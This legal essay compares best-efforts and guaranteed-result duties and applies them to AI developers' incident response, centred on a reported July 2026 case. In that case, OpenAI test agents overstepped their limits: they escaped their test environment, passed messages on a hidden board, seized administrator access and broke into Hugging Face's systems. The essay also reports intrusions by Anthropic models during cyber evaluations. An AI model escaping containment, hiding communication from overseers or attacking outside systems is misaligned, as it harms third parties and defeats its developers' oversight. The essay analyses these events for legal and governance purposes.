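# Legal standards for AI developers' duties after serious incidents: best efforts or guaranteed results

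## What it means to owe an effort or a result

When an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, the law can require the company that developed it to shut the system down, notify the authorities, fix the fault, and compensate the victims. Legislators can write each of these duties as a requirement either to try hard enough or to achieve a stated result. Lawyers drew this distinction long before AI. A doctor, for example, owes a patient careful treatment and has not breached that duty if the patient dies despite it. A carrier owes delivery of a parcel, so it is in breach if the parcel never arrives, even if its drivers did their best.

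The doctor has an effort duty, which means taking the steps a competent party would take. A party breaches it only by failing to take those steps. The carrier has a result duty, which means bringing about a stated outcome. A party breaches it if the outcome is missing, unless an excuse applies. The difference matters most in court, where a patient usually has to show what a competent doctor would have done differently, which takes expert witnesses and much argument about professional standards. The owner of a lost parcel has to show only that the carrier took it and did not deliver it.

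### The French distinction and the UNIDROIT test

The usual names for the two duties, obligations of means and obligations of result, come from France. The law professor René Demogue drew the distinction in his 1925 treatise on obligations. He read two seemingly conflicting articles of the French Civil Code as governing different kinds of promise. One article required the care of a prudent person, while the other made a party pay damages for any failure to perform unless an outside cause explained it. The courts adopted the distinction, and in the Mercier case of 1936 France's highest civil court held that a doctor promises conscientious and attentive care in line with the science of the day, not a cure. Carriers have a stricter duty under the Code, which makes them liable for lost or damaged goods unless they prove *force majeure*, an event outside their control.

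The same distinction appears in the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a non-binding model code from an intergovernmental institute in Rome. Under Article 5.1.4, a party that owes a result must achieve it, and missing it is a breach in itself, subject to *force majeure*. A party that owes best efforts must do what "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would do. The official comment, reproduced in the Unilex database, illustrates this with two distributors. One promises to sell 15,000 items in a year, sells 13,000, and has plainly not met its obligation. The other promises its best efforts to expand sales, so it must provide the advertising, customer visits and service that a reasonable firm in its position would, but it need not reach a particular sales figure.

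This test is objective, so a firm that tried hard but incompetently cannot use its sincerity as a defence. According to the comment, a highly specialised company chosen for its expertise is held to a higher standard than a less sophisticated one. A leading AI laboratory would therefore be judged against other leading laboratories, not against the average software company.

Contracts often leave the kind of duty unclear, so Article 5.1.5 lists four factors, among others, for judges to weigh. The first is the contract's wording. A builder who undertakes that work "will be completed before 31 December" must finish by that date, while one who undertakes only to try has to make the effort. The second is the price and other terms, since an unusually high price, or a penalty for missing the outcome, suggests that the parties meant a guarantee. The third is the risk normally involved in achieving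 the result. In the comment's example, a space agency agrees to put a satellite into orbit when 22% of past launches have failed, so nobody could expect it to guarantee success. A seller who promises 20 tons of steel on 30 June runs no special risk and must deliver the steel. The fourth is the other party's influence over the result. A company that trains a customer's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it, because they may not turn up or pay attention.

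Incident response includes both kinds of task. Tracking down every stolen copy of a model is more like the satellite launch example, while sending a regulator a notice by Friday is more like the steel example.

A single contract can contain both kinds of duty. In the comment's example, a firm that repairs a machine may owe best efforts on the quality of the repair and a definite result on the replacement of certain parts. The articles on public permits also combine the two. A party that needs an export licence must take the "necessary measures" to get it, which the comment reads as a duty of best efforts. The party has to pursue appeals that are reasonable in the circumstances and have a good chance of success, but it is not responsible for a refusal, which is an official's decision. Notifying the other party of the outcome, however, is entirely within its control, and failing to do so when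 notice is appropriate is a breach.

### Best efforts in American and English courts

According to Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours*, the leading American case on the phrase "best efforts" is *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979), in which Judge Friendly applied New York law. Falstaff, a brewer, had bought the Ballantine brands in 1972 for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel it sold over six years. It also promised its best efforts to "promote and maintain a high volume of sales". By mid-1975 the brands had lost $22 million on Falstaff's own count. A new controlling investor, Paul Kalmanovitz, then cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed the depot that had served small shops and bars around New York. By 1976 Falstaff had returned to profit, but Ballantine's sales were 46% below their 1974 level, compared with a fall of 13%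 for all brewers outside the largest 15.

Falstaff's lawyers argued that the promise did not require it to bear more than trivial losses. Friendly accepted that Falstaff did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy. But once the danger of insolvency had passed, Falstaff at least had to explore whether it could slow Ballantine's decline without substantial losses. Treating Ballantine as well as its own brands was not enough, because Falstaff was free to sacrifice sales volume for profit with its own beers but had given up some of that freedom with Ballantine when it made the promise.

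The most useful part of the ruling for other fields concerns proof. The seller's trustee only had to show that Falstaff did not care what happened to Ballantine's sales volume, without identifying the steps Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster, but it failed to do so.

It is unclear how strict "best efforts" is compared with related standards. Thau found in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* (2021) that most American jurisdictions, including New York and Delaware, have rejected the idea that "best efforts" is stricter than "reasonable efforts". Many American practitioners believe that it is. It is also unclear whether best efforts requires more than good faith. Farnsworth's treatise on contracts, which Mondaq quotes, makes diligence the essence of best efforts and ranks the duty above ordinary good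 faith. But a footnote in Friendly's opinion mentions New York cases that suggest a milder standard, good faith in light of one's own capabilities. A statute that uses "best efforts" without defining it brings in the same uncertainty.

English contracts use the term "best endeavours", and the case lawyers discuss most often for its limits is between Jet2.com, a low-cost airline, and Blackpool Airport. In 2005 the airport agreed to use its best endeavours to promote Jet2.com's services for 15 years. For more than four years it handled the airline's flights outside its normal hours of 7 am to 9 pm, but in October 2010 it gave a week's notice that it would stop. Judge Mackie found a breach in *Jet2.Com Ltd v Blackpool Airport Ltd* (2011), and the Court of Appeal agreed the next year by two judges to one. The law firm HSF Kramer analysed the appeal ruling in *Court of Appeal decision on best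 endeavours clause* (2012).

The airport had argued that best endeavours never required it to sacrifice its own commercial interests. The majority held that this depended on the contract. Early and late flights were essential to a low-cost airline's business, so the parties could hardly have meant to let the airport stop handling them merely because they lost money. Lord Justice Moore-Bick saw merit in the argument that the airport might not have to keep incurring losses for a failing business if it became clear that Jet2 could never run profitable services from Blackpool. The trial judge also considered that the more control a party has over the result, the harder it is for that party to use its own interests as an excuse. An airport sets its own opening hours, much as an AI developer controls whether a model runs on its own servers. The developer has little control over a copy that someone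 else has downloaded.

Lord Justice Lewison dissented. He thought the clause was too open-ended to bind anyone, and that a court that read opening hours into it was writing a contract the parties had not made. Moore-Bick replied, in a passage quoted in Macfarlanes' *Using your best endeavours*, that such a duty can bind even where a court may find it difficult to tell whether a party has broken it. That seems right for a contract between two companies that chose their own words. Lewison's objection has more force against a statute backed by fines, because a company that faces punishment has a stronger claim to know in advance what would count as enough. HSF Kramer's advice to people drafting contracts, to name the steps or at least the criteria for judging them, also suits legislators.

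### Due diligence and the size of the risk

In international law, duties of effort are usually called duties of due diligence, meaning the care expected of a party given what it knows, what it can do and how grave the risk is. One of the clearest judicial accounts concerns deep-sea mining. A company needs a state sponsor to explore or mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives that state a responsibility "to ensure" that the company obeys the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted those words in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

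In everyday English, to ensure something is to guarantee it. The Chamber instead read "ensure" in the treaty as an obligation "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", partly because the French and Spanish texts use *veiller à* and *velar*, which are closer to watching over a thing. It also reasoned that it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a private company, but unsatisfactory to let the state disclaim all responsibility for private conduct. The sponsoring state must therefore pass laws, supervise and enforce, using measures that are "reasonably appropriate", and cannot rely on a private agreement with the company instead. The word "ensure" in an AI statute may likewise not demand a result.

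The Chamber declined to fix the content of due diligence, because measures that were diligent enough at one time may fall short later, as knowledge and technology improve. The standard is also stricter for riskier activities. Prospecting for minerals, for example, is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than exploiting it. This follows from the idea of reasonable care, since a careful party will accept more trouble and expense to avoid a worse harm.

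In the seabed opinion, the relevant risk is the danger to others, and a high danger is a reason to require more effort. This differs from the UNIDROIT articles, where a high chance that the party would fail to perform was a reason to require efforts rather than a guarantee. Both risks would be high if a developer had to contain a dangerous system that nobody knows how to contain reliably. The UNIDROIT reasoning would weigh against requiring the developer to succeed, but under the Chamber's reasoning the developer would still have to make nearly every possible effort.

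A state also fails in its diligence if it disregards plausible signs of danger, even where the scientific evidence is incomplete. The duty to take a precautionary approach can be stricter for a state with better scientific knowledge and technical means, but the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to rich and poor sponsoring states. The Chamber reasoned that mining companies would otherwise set up in whichever country had the lightest controls.

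The Chamber said that sponsoring states have "direct obligations" in addition to due diligence, including assisting the International Seabed Authority, which oversees the mining, and conducting environmental impact assessments. A state that breaches one of these obligations cannot escape liability by pointing to the laws it passed to control the company.

In its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice discussed due diligence, recalling that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. Parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in line with their respective capabilities, the American Society of International Law reports. The Court called the standard stringent because of the gravity of the threat. It found that preparing and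 communicating a national climate plan under the agreement is an obligation of result, so a state that fails to do so breaches the treaty. For the measures meant to fulfil the plan, the state owes its best efforts.

### What the duty demands, who proves it and who pays

Debates about effort and result often conflate three questions: what the duty requires, who must prove that a party met it, and who pays for the harm. A legislature can answer each separately.

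The burden of proof determines who loses if the court cannot tell whether enough was done. An effort duty is lenient when the victim carries that burden and can be severe when the company does. Falstaff owed only efforts, yet it lost because it could not show that further efforts would have been useless or ruinous. Similarly, under British safety law, an employer accused of doing less than was "reasonably practicable" must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The seabed opinion instead requires a claimant against a sponsoring state to prove that the state's own failure caused the damage, and the Chamber refused to presume the link. After an AI incident, the developer would control most of the logs, test results and access to engineers, so who carries the burden could decide more cases than whether the duty requires "best" or "reasonable" efforts.

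People easily mistake strict liability for a duty to achieve a result. Strict liability is an obligation to pay for harm whether or not the payer was careless, so a company may owe compensation even if it acted lawfully throughout. A company that misses a required result, by contrast, has acted unlawfully, and a regulator may be able to fine it even if nobody was hurt. The Chamber noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with a limit on the amount owed.

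An effort duty on its own can leave victims with nothing. The Chamber considered what happens when a mining company causes damage it cannot fully pay for, even though the sponsoring state took every appropriate measure. Some governments argued that the state should cover the rest. The Chamber held that the treaty did not allow this, ruled out strict liability for sponsoring states, and could only suggest that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund. The International Court of Justice set a similar limit in its climate opinion. Some participants wanted it to address damage from lawful acts as well, but it addressed only the consequences of breach. When harm occurs even though everyone was careful, the victim bears the loss unless a third party pays or the law imposes liability without fault.

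### Six duties after an incident

A developer's obligations after a serious AI incident fall under six heads.

1. Stop it. The developer ends harm that is still going on, for example by disabling the system or cutting off a user's access.
2. Report it to a public authority, and sometimes to the people it affected.
3. Investigate it, which includes keeping the evidence.
4. Correct the cause. Statutes often speak of corrective action, meaning a step that removes the cause of an incident or limits its effects, such as disabling, withdrawing or repairing a system. The term therefore overlaps with stopping the harm.
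5. Compensate those who suffered loss.
6. Cooperate with authorities and with other companies, by answering questions, sharing information or lending help.

One law may set different standards for different duties. It could require a report within a fixed number of hours, a reasonable investigation, and compensation regardless of fault. It could also apply both standards to a single duty, by requiring a report to arrive on time (a result) and to be as complete as diligent inquiry can make it (an effort). Even a fixed deadline may depend on effort if it runs only from when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may then never miss the deadline, unless the law also requires it to monitor its systems.

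## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not intend this and at first did not know about it. The models were working as agents, pursuing long tasks with software tools and without a person approving each step. OpenAI has since published a dated account of its response, so readers can check that response against each of the six duties.

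### From the first signs to public disclosure

The first warning came in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI did not say in the report what the team did next.

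On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a shared internal service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Heavy use by the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked a flaw and reported it to the software's vendor, JFrog. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

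The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July, before either company had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

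OpenAI's own alert sounded at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

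In that first post, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as a "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the link.

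### What OpenAI did afterwards

By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's family of models, and OpenAI had locked away the models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. But on 29 July, it had to shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

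OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026), but its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI hired outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, worked with JFrog on fixes, and committed to notifying the owners of the other services its agents had used.

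OpenAI's most concrete change was a rule for when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. The company now uses software to scan its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, a method called chain-of-thought monitoring. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report.

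The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the test running, much as Judge Friendly put it on Falstaff. It would probably have made a difference on 27 June, because the staff on call had confirmed that the agents were misusing the service and so could not have dismissed the alert as false. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, so its reach depends on how OpenAI grades alerts. Those monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The rule is also company policy, which OpenAI can change.

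### The limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

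The investigation covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI set this period, which left out the sighting in late May and the detection on 19 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response therefore comes from OpenAI, although Hugging Face confirmed some of it.

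OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI had contained over 100. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

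The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that they worried their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

Some online commenters accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes, has. METR also envisages a proper investigation as broader than the one it carried out. According to The Decoder, such an investigation would establish, for example, which safeguards were active. The criticism is fair with regard to the response to the incident, which the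 researchers had no mandate to examine. Their findings on the agents' behaviour are more solid, because they saw a large body of original records and disclosed the gaps in them.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three intrusions into other organisations' systems among 141,006 test runs, the oldest from April. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

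While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief. It said that it should have avoided such strong claims, and that the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly.

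Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had given. Anthropic's agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

OpenAI and Anthropic differed more in how long they took to discover the intrusions than in how quickly they gave notice afterwards. OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic took about three months to discover the April intrusion and at least six to discover the one from January, then notified the organisations three days after finding them. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

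Under an effort duty, Anthropic's main failing would therefore be that it did not start searching its existing records sooner. It found three intrusions within two days of starting. Other developers will now find it harder to claim they did not know about the risk. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that the risk was "no longer hypothetical" after the two companies' disclosures.

### The six duties, judged twice

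The verdicts below apply the general standards from the previous section, not any particular statute. The Next Web noted that European reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Verdicts on duties of effort rest on the information available at the time, and the table assumes an outcome for each duty of result.

| Duty | Verdict under an effort duty | Outcome assumed for the result duty | Verdict under the result duty |
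|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Breach if the May and June sightings count as OpenAI's knowledge; otherwise arguable | No further unauthorised access after 5 July | Breach |
| Report | Met after 20 July | Victim notified within 72 hours of the intrusion | Breach |
| Investigate | Weak before 19 July, strong afterwards | Causes of both the intrusion and the late response established by 26 August | Breach |
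| Correct | Arguable for the July fix, probably met for the later changes | No further escape | Breach for the July fix; open for the later changes |
| Compensate | Unclear | Hugging Face's losses repaid | No payment reported |
| Cooperate | Largely met | Outside investigators can examine the whole response | Breach |

The agents regained internet access three days after OpenAI opened the security incident, and Hugging Face had to end the intrusion into its own systems. If OpenAI had a duty to guarantee that the harm stopped, these facts would be enough to show a breach. A *force majeure* defence based on the agents' use of previously unknown flaws in another company's software would be weak, because the agents were OpenAI's own and it had chosen to restart them.

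Under an effort duty, OpenAI would have a stronger defence. Its responders closed the flaw they had found and told the vendor, which is good practice. But they knew that an intruder had taken control of the service, and they had preserved storage that probably contained the agents' messages. A careful team might have read that storage before restarting the tests two days later. The five and a half hours that passed on 19 July also look long compared with the 30-minute rule, but OpenAI adopted that rule because of the incident, so it is poor evidence of what competence required beforehand.

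OpenAI reported the incident quickly once it understood what had happened. It would have met a 72-hour deadline that ran from 20 July, but missed one that ran from the intrusion. Its published timeline lists no notice to a public authority. Both companies later corrected or withdrew claims in their first public accounts, so a duty to get the first account right would have put both in breach and given them a reason to publish later. A duty of best efforts works better for the content of reports, provided that the company corrects its mistakes openly. Dubach similarly says in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that silent changes would be a failure of public reporting, but dated corrections are not.

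After 20 July OpenAI put considerable work into its investigation. It reviewed millions of records of its models' behaviour, brought in outside experts and published a long report, although Forlini noted that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. OpenAI explained in detail how the agents got out and what in their training had encouraged them, but said it was still reviewing why its staff had responded so late. Even a diligent investigator may not find a cause by a fixed date. It is easier to require a developer to guarantee that evidence is preserved, but the agents complicated this too. They had administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board for the outside researchers, who could not rule out that agents had altered it.

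Correcting the cause shows the difference between the two standards most clearly. OpenAI has isolated its test environments more strictly, extended its monitoring and changed how it trains its models. These are substantial efforts, but nobody yet knows whether they will work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that, with current systems, AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Under the UNIDROIT factors, that is a reason to require best efforts rather than success. It is also a reason to ask whether a developer should run such a test at all, since that decision is fully within its control.

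Compensation is hard to judge because OpenAI's accounts of the incident mention no payment and give no figure for Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to a programme that supplies OpenAI models for cyber defence, and helped its teams use them. This help might count in OpenAI's favour under an effort duty, but Hugging Face would still bear whatever it had spent on its own investigation and repairs. An effort duty to compensate therefore makes little sense, because a developer could meet it without covering the victim's losses.

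OpenAI cooperated well with the affected companies. It contributed to Hugging Face's report on the incident and worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and test the fixes. It was also more open with the outside researchers than it had first agreed to be. But if the required result were a full outside examination of its response, OpenAI would have failed, because it excluded that subject from the start.

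### Whose knowledge counts

Whether OpenAI met a best-efforts duty to stop the harm depends on what it knew when it restarted the tests on 7 July. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. OpenAI said, more narrowly, that an internal team had seen this and that the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders of the July response.

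If a team's knowledge counts as the company's, OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that its agents could escape and share what they learned, which would be very hard to defend. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, OpenAI restarted the tests after fixing the one serious flaw it knew about, and a court might find that reasonable.

The alert of 27 June weakens the second reading. OpenAI's own incident responders handled the alert and identified the message board eight days before the July incident opened. The information had therefore reached the people responsible for such alerts, not just a research team with no role in security, but it still did not reach those in charge on 5 July.

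American law often treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer, but courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court accepted that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. The judges worried that companies could otherwise avoid liability by dividing up information. In 2010, another federal appeals court rejected that approach in a case about false claims against the government, because combining employees' knowledge could make a company liable for fraud when no single employee had the required state of mind. Breaching a best-efforts duty is more like negligence than fraud, so combining employees' knowledge seems the better fit.

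It is also possible to find a breach without deciding who knew. A competent company makes sure that warnings reach the people who can act on them, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. It had good reason to take such signs seriously. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 METR published a study of 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping their test environments. OpenAI was one of four companies that had supplied models and information for the study. These incidents were plausible signs of danger in the terms of the seabed opinion.

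OpenAI would argue that hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, and that no large company can send every odd test result to its leadership. Its own statements give this defense little support. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which concedes only that a faster response was possible. But in the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes close to conceding that a competent company would have responded faster.

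The question of when a company knows something would also decide when a reporting period began. If the law had required developers to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours of learning of it, OpenAI's 72 hours would have ended in May on one view of knowledge and not begun until July on the other. A legislature could settle this in advance by requiring staff who see an escape to tell a named officer within a fixed time, and by starting the company's reporting period when the first employee sees the escape.

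## EU law: what AI providers must do after a serious incident

The main reporting periods in the EU's AI Act start when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, so the Act also raises the question of whose knowledge counts. The Act came into force in August 2024 and places most of its duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. It has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

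High-risk systems include those used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and running power grids. They also include AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, which come under Annex I. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

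Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces, defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not count, nor does an agent's escape from a test environment unless it leads to one of these harms.

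Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with their incident duties since August 2025, but providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, providers of Annex III systems must report incidents from 2 December 2027, and providers of Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The delay seems to affect Article 73, which requires these reports, only indirectly. The amended *Article 113* postpones the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, and until that part applies, no systems fall under Article 73.

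### What Articles 20, 73 and 55 require

The European Commission's *Article 20* text requires corrective action when a provider considers, or has "reason to consider", that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act. The provider must immediately take the necessary steps to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", and tell distributors and the organisations using the system. If the provider becomes aware that the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

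This comes close to a result duty for a system on the provider's own servers, because the provider can always switch it off. The provider may choose among the steps, but it has little excuse for leaving a non-compliant system running. It has less control over copies on customers' machines. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system, so a provider that makes a proper attempt has carried out a recall even if some copies stay in use.

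Article 20 applies when a system breaches the Act's requirements, even if no one was hurt, while Article 73 applies when there has been harm. The European Commission's *Article 73* text gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident in most cases, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

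Providers normally report to the authority that supervises AI products in the country where the incident occurred. But under the July 2026 amendments, a provider that built its high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It does not require them to carry out those measures. The duty to act comes from other parts of Article 55, which require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from a model's development, and to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". As in the seabed treaty, "ensure" does not create a guarantee here, because the protection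 only has to be adequate.

| Duty | Deciding words | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a non-compliant system (Article 20) | "necessary corrective actions", "as appropriate" | Mixture: close to a result where the provider controls the system, effort for copies elsewhere |
| Tell distributors and users (Article 20) | "shall inform" | Result |
| Investigate a risky system (Article 20) | "immediately investigate the causes" | Effort, with an immediate start |
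| Report on time (Article 73) | "not later than" 2, 10 or 15 days | Result, once the provider is aware |
| Give full information (Article 73) | "initial report that is incomplete" | Mixture: gaps allowed at first, but a complete report must follow |
| Investigate and correct after an incident (Article 73) | "necessary investigations", "corrective action" | Effort |
| Preserve evidence (Article 73) | "shall not perform any investigation which involves altering" | Result: a ban that lasts until the provider informs the authorities |
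| Cooperate (Article 73) | "shall cooperate" | Effort |
| Keep records of incidents (Article 55) | "keep track of, document" | Mixture: records must exist, but finding the incidents takes diligence |
| Report to the AI Office (Article 55) | "without undue delay" | Effort |

The Act mostly requires results for tasks whose outcome the provider controls, such as sending a notice or leaving a system unaltered, and effort for tasks at which a competent provider might still fail, such as finding a cause. This is close to the UNIDROIT approach, although the Act does not use the vocabulary of means and results.

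### When the deadlines start

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report immediately once it suspects a causal link.

This leaves providers an argument for delay. The definition of a serious incident includes causing harm, so a provider could say that it was not "aware" of one until it knew that its system was involved. The 15-day limit would then add little to the existing duty to report as soon as a link looks reasonably likely. A court would probably prefer to start the period when the provider learns of the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system.

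The Commission's draft does not settle whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under EU guidance on medical devices, from which the draft borrows its examples of serious harm to health, a manufacturer becomes aware when any employee or representative first receives the information. If the Commission adopted that rule for AI, a company could no longer argue that it was unaware because a warning had not reached its leaders. Companies would also report more events that turned out to be trivial, but the option to submit an incomplete first report makes early reporting less of a burden.

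Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, which makes it harder for them to avoid becoming aware of an incident by not looking. Article 20 requires a provider to correct a system when it has "reason to consider" that the system does not comply with the Act, so it covers a provider that ignored strong evidence. The duty to correct can therefore begin before the duty to report.

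### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and later published a draft, which was open for consultation until 7 November. It does not appear to have adopted a final version, and Latvia's central bank still lists the guidance as a draft. The draft covers only high-risk systems, but it shows how the Commission interprets the definition of a serious incident.

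The draft's basic test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Indirect causes count, as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. But the European Commission would limit this to systems that people use as intended or misuse in foreseeable ways, so a provider would not have to report harm from a user's unexpected error.

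Several of the thresholds are high. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for example, it destroys equipment that can't readily be replaced or corrupts essential records that nobody can reliably restore. A blackout that engineers fix in a day might therefore fall outside the definition even if it affected millions of people. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale.

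The draft is stricter on speed. Article 73 says a provider "may" submit an incomplete first report, while the draft says it "should" if necessary to report on time. A provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should report anyway. Cooperating with the authorities includes replying within 24 hours, and organisations that use a system have 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident.

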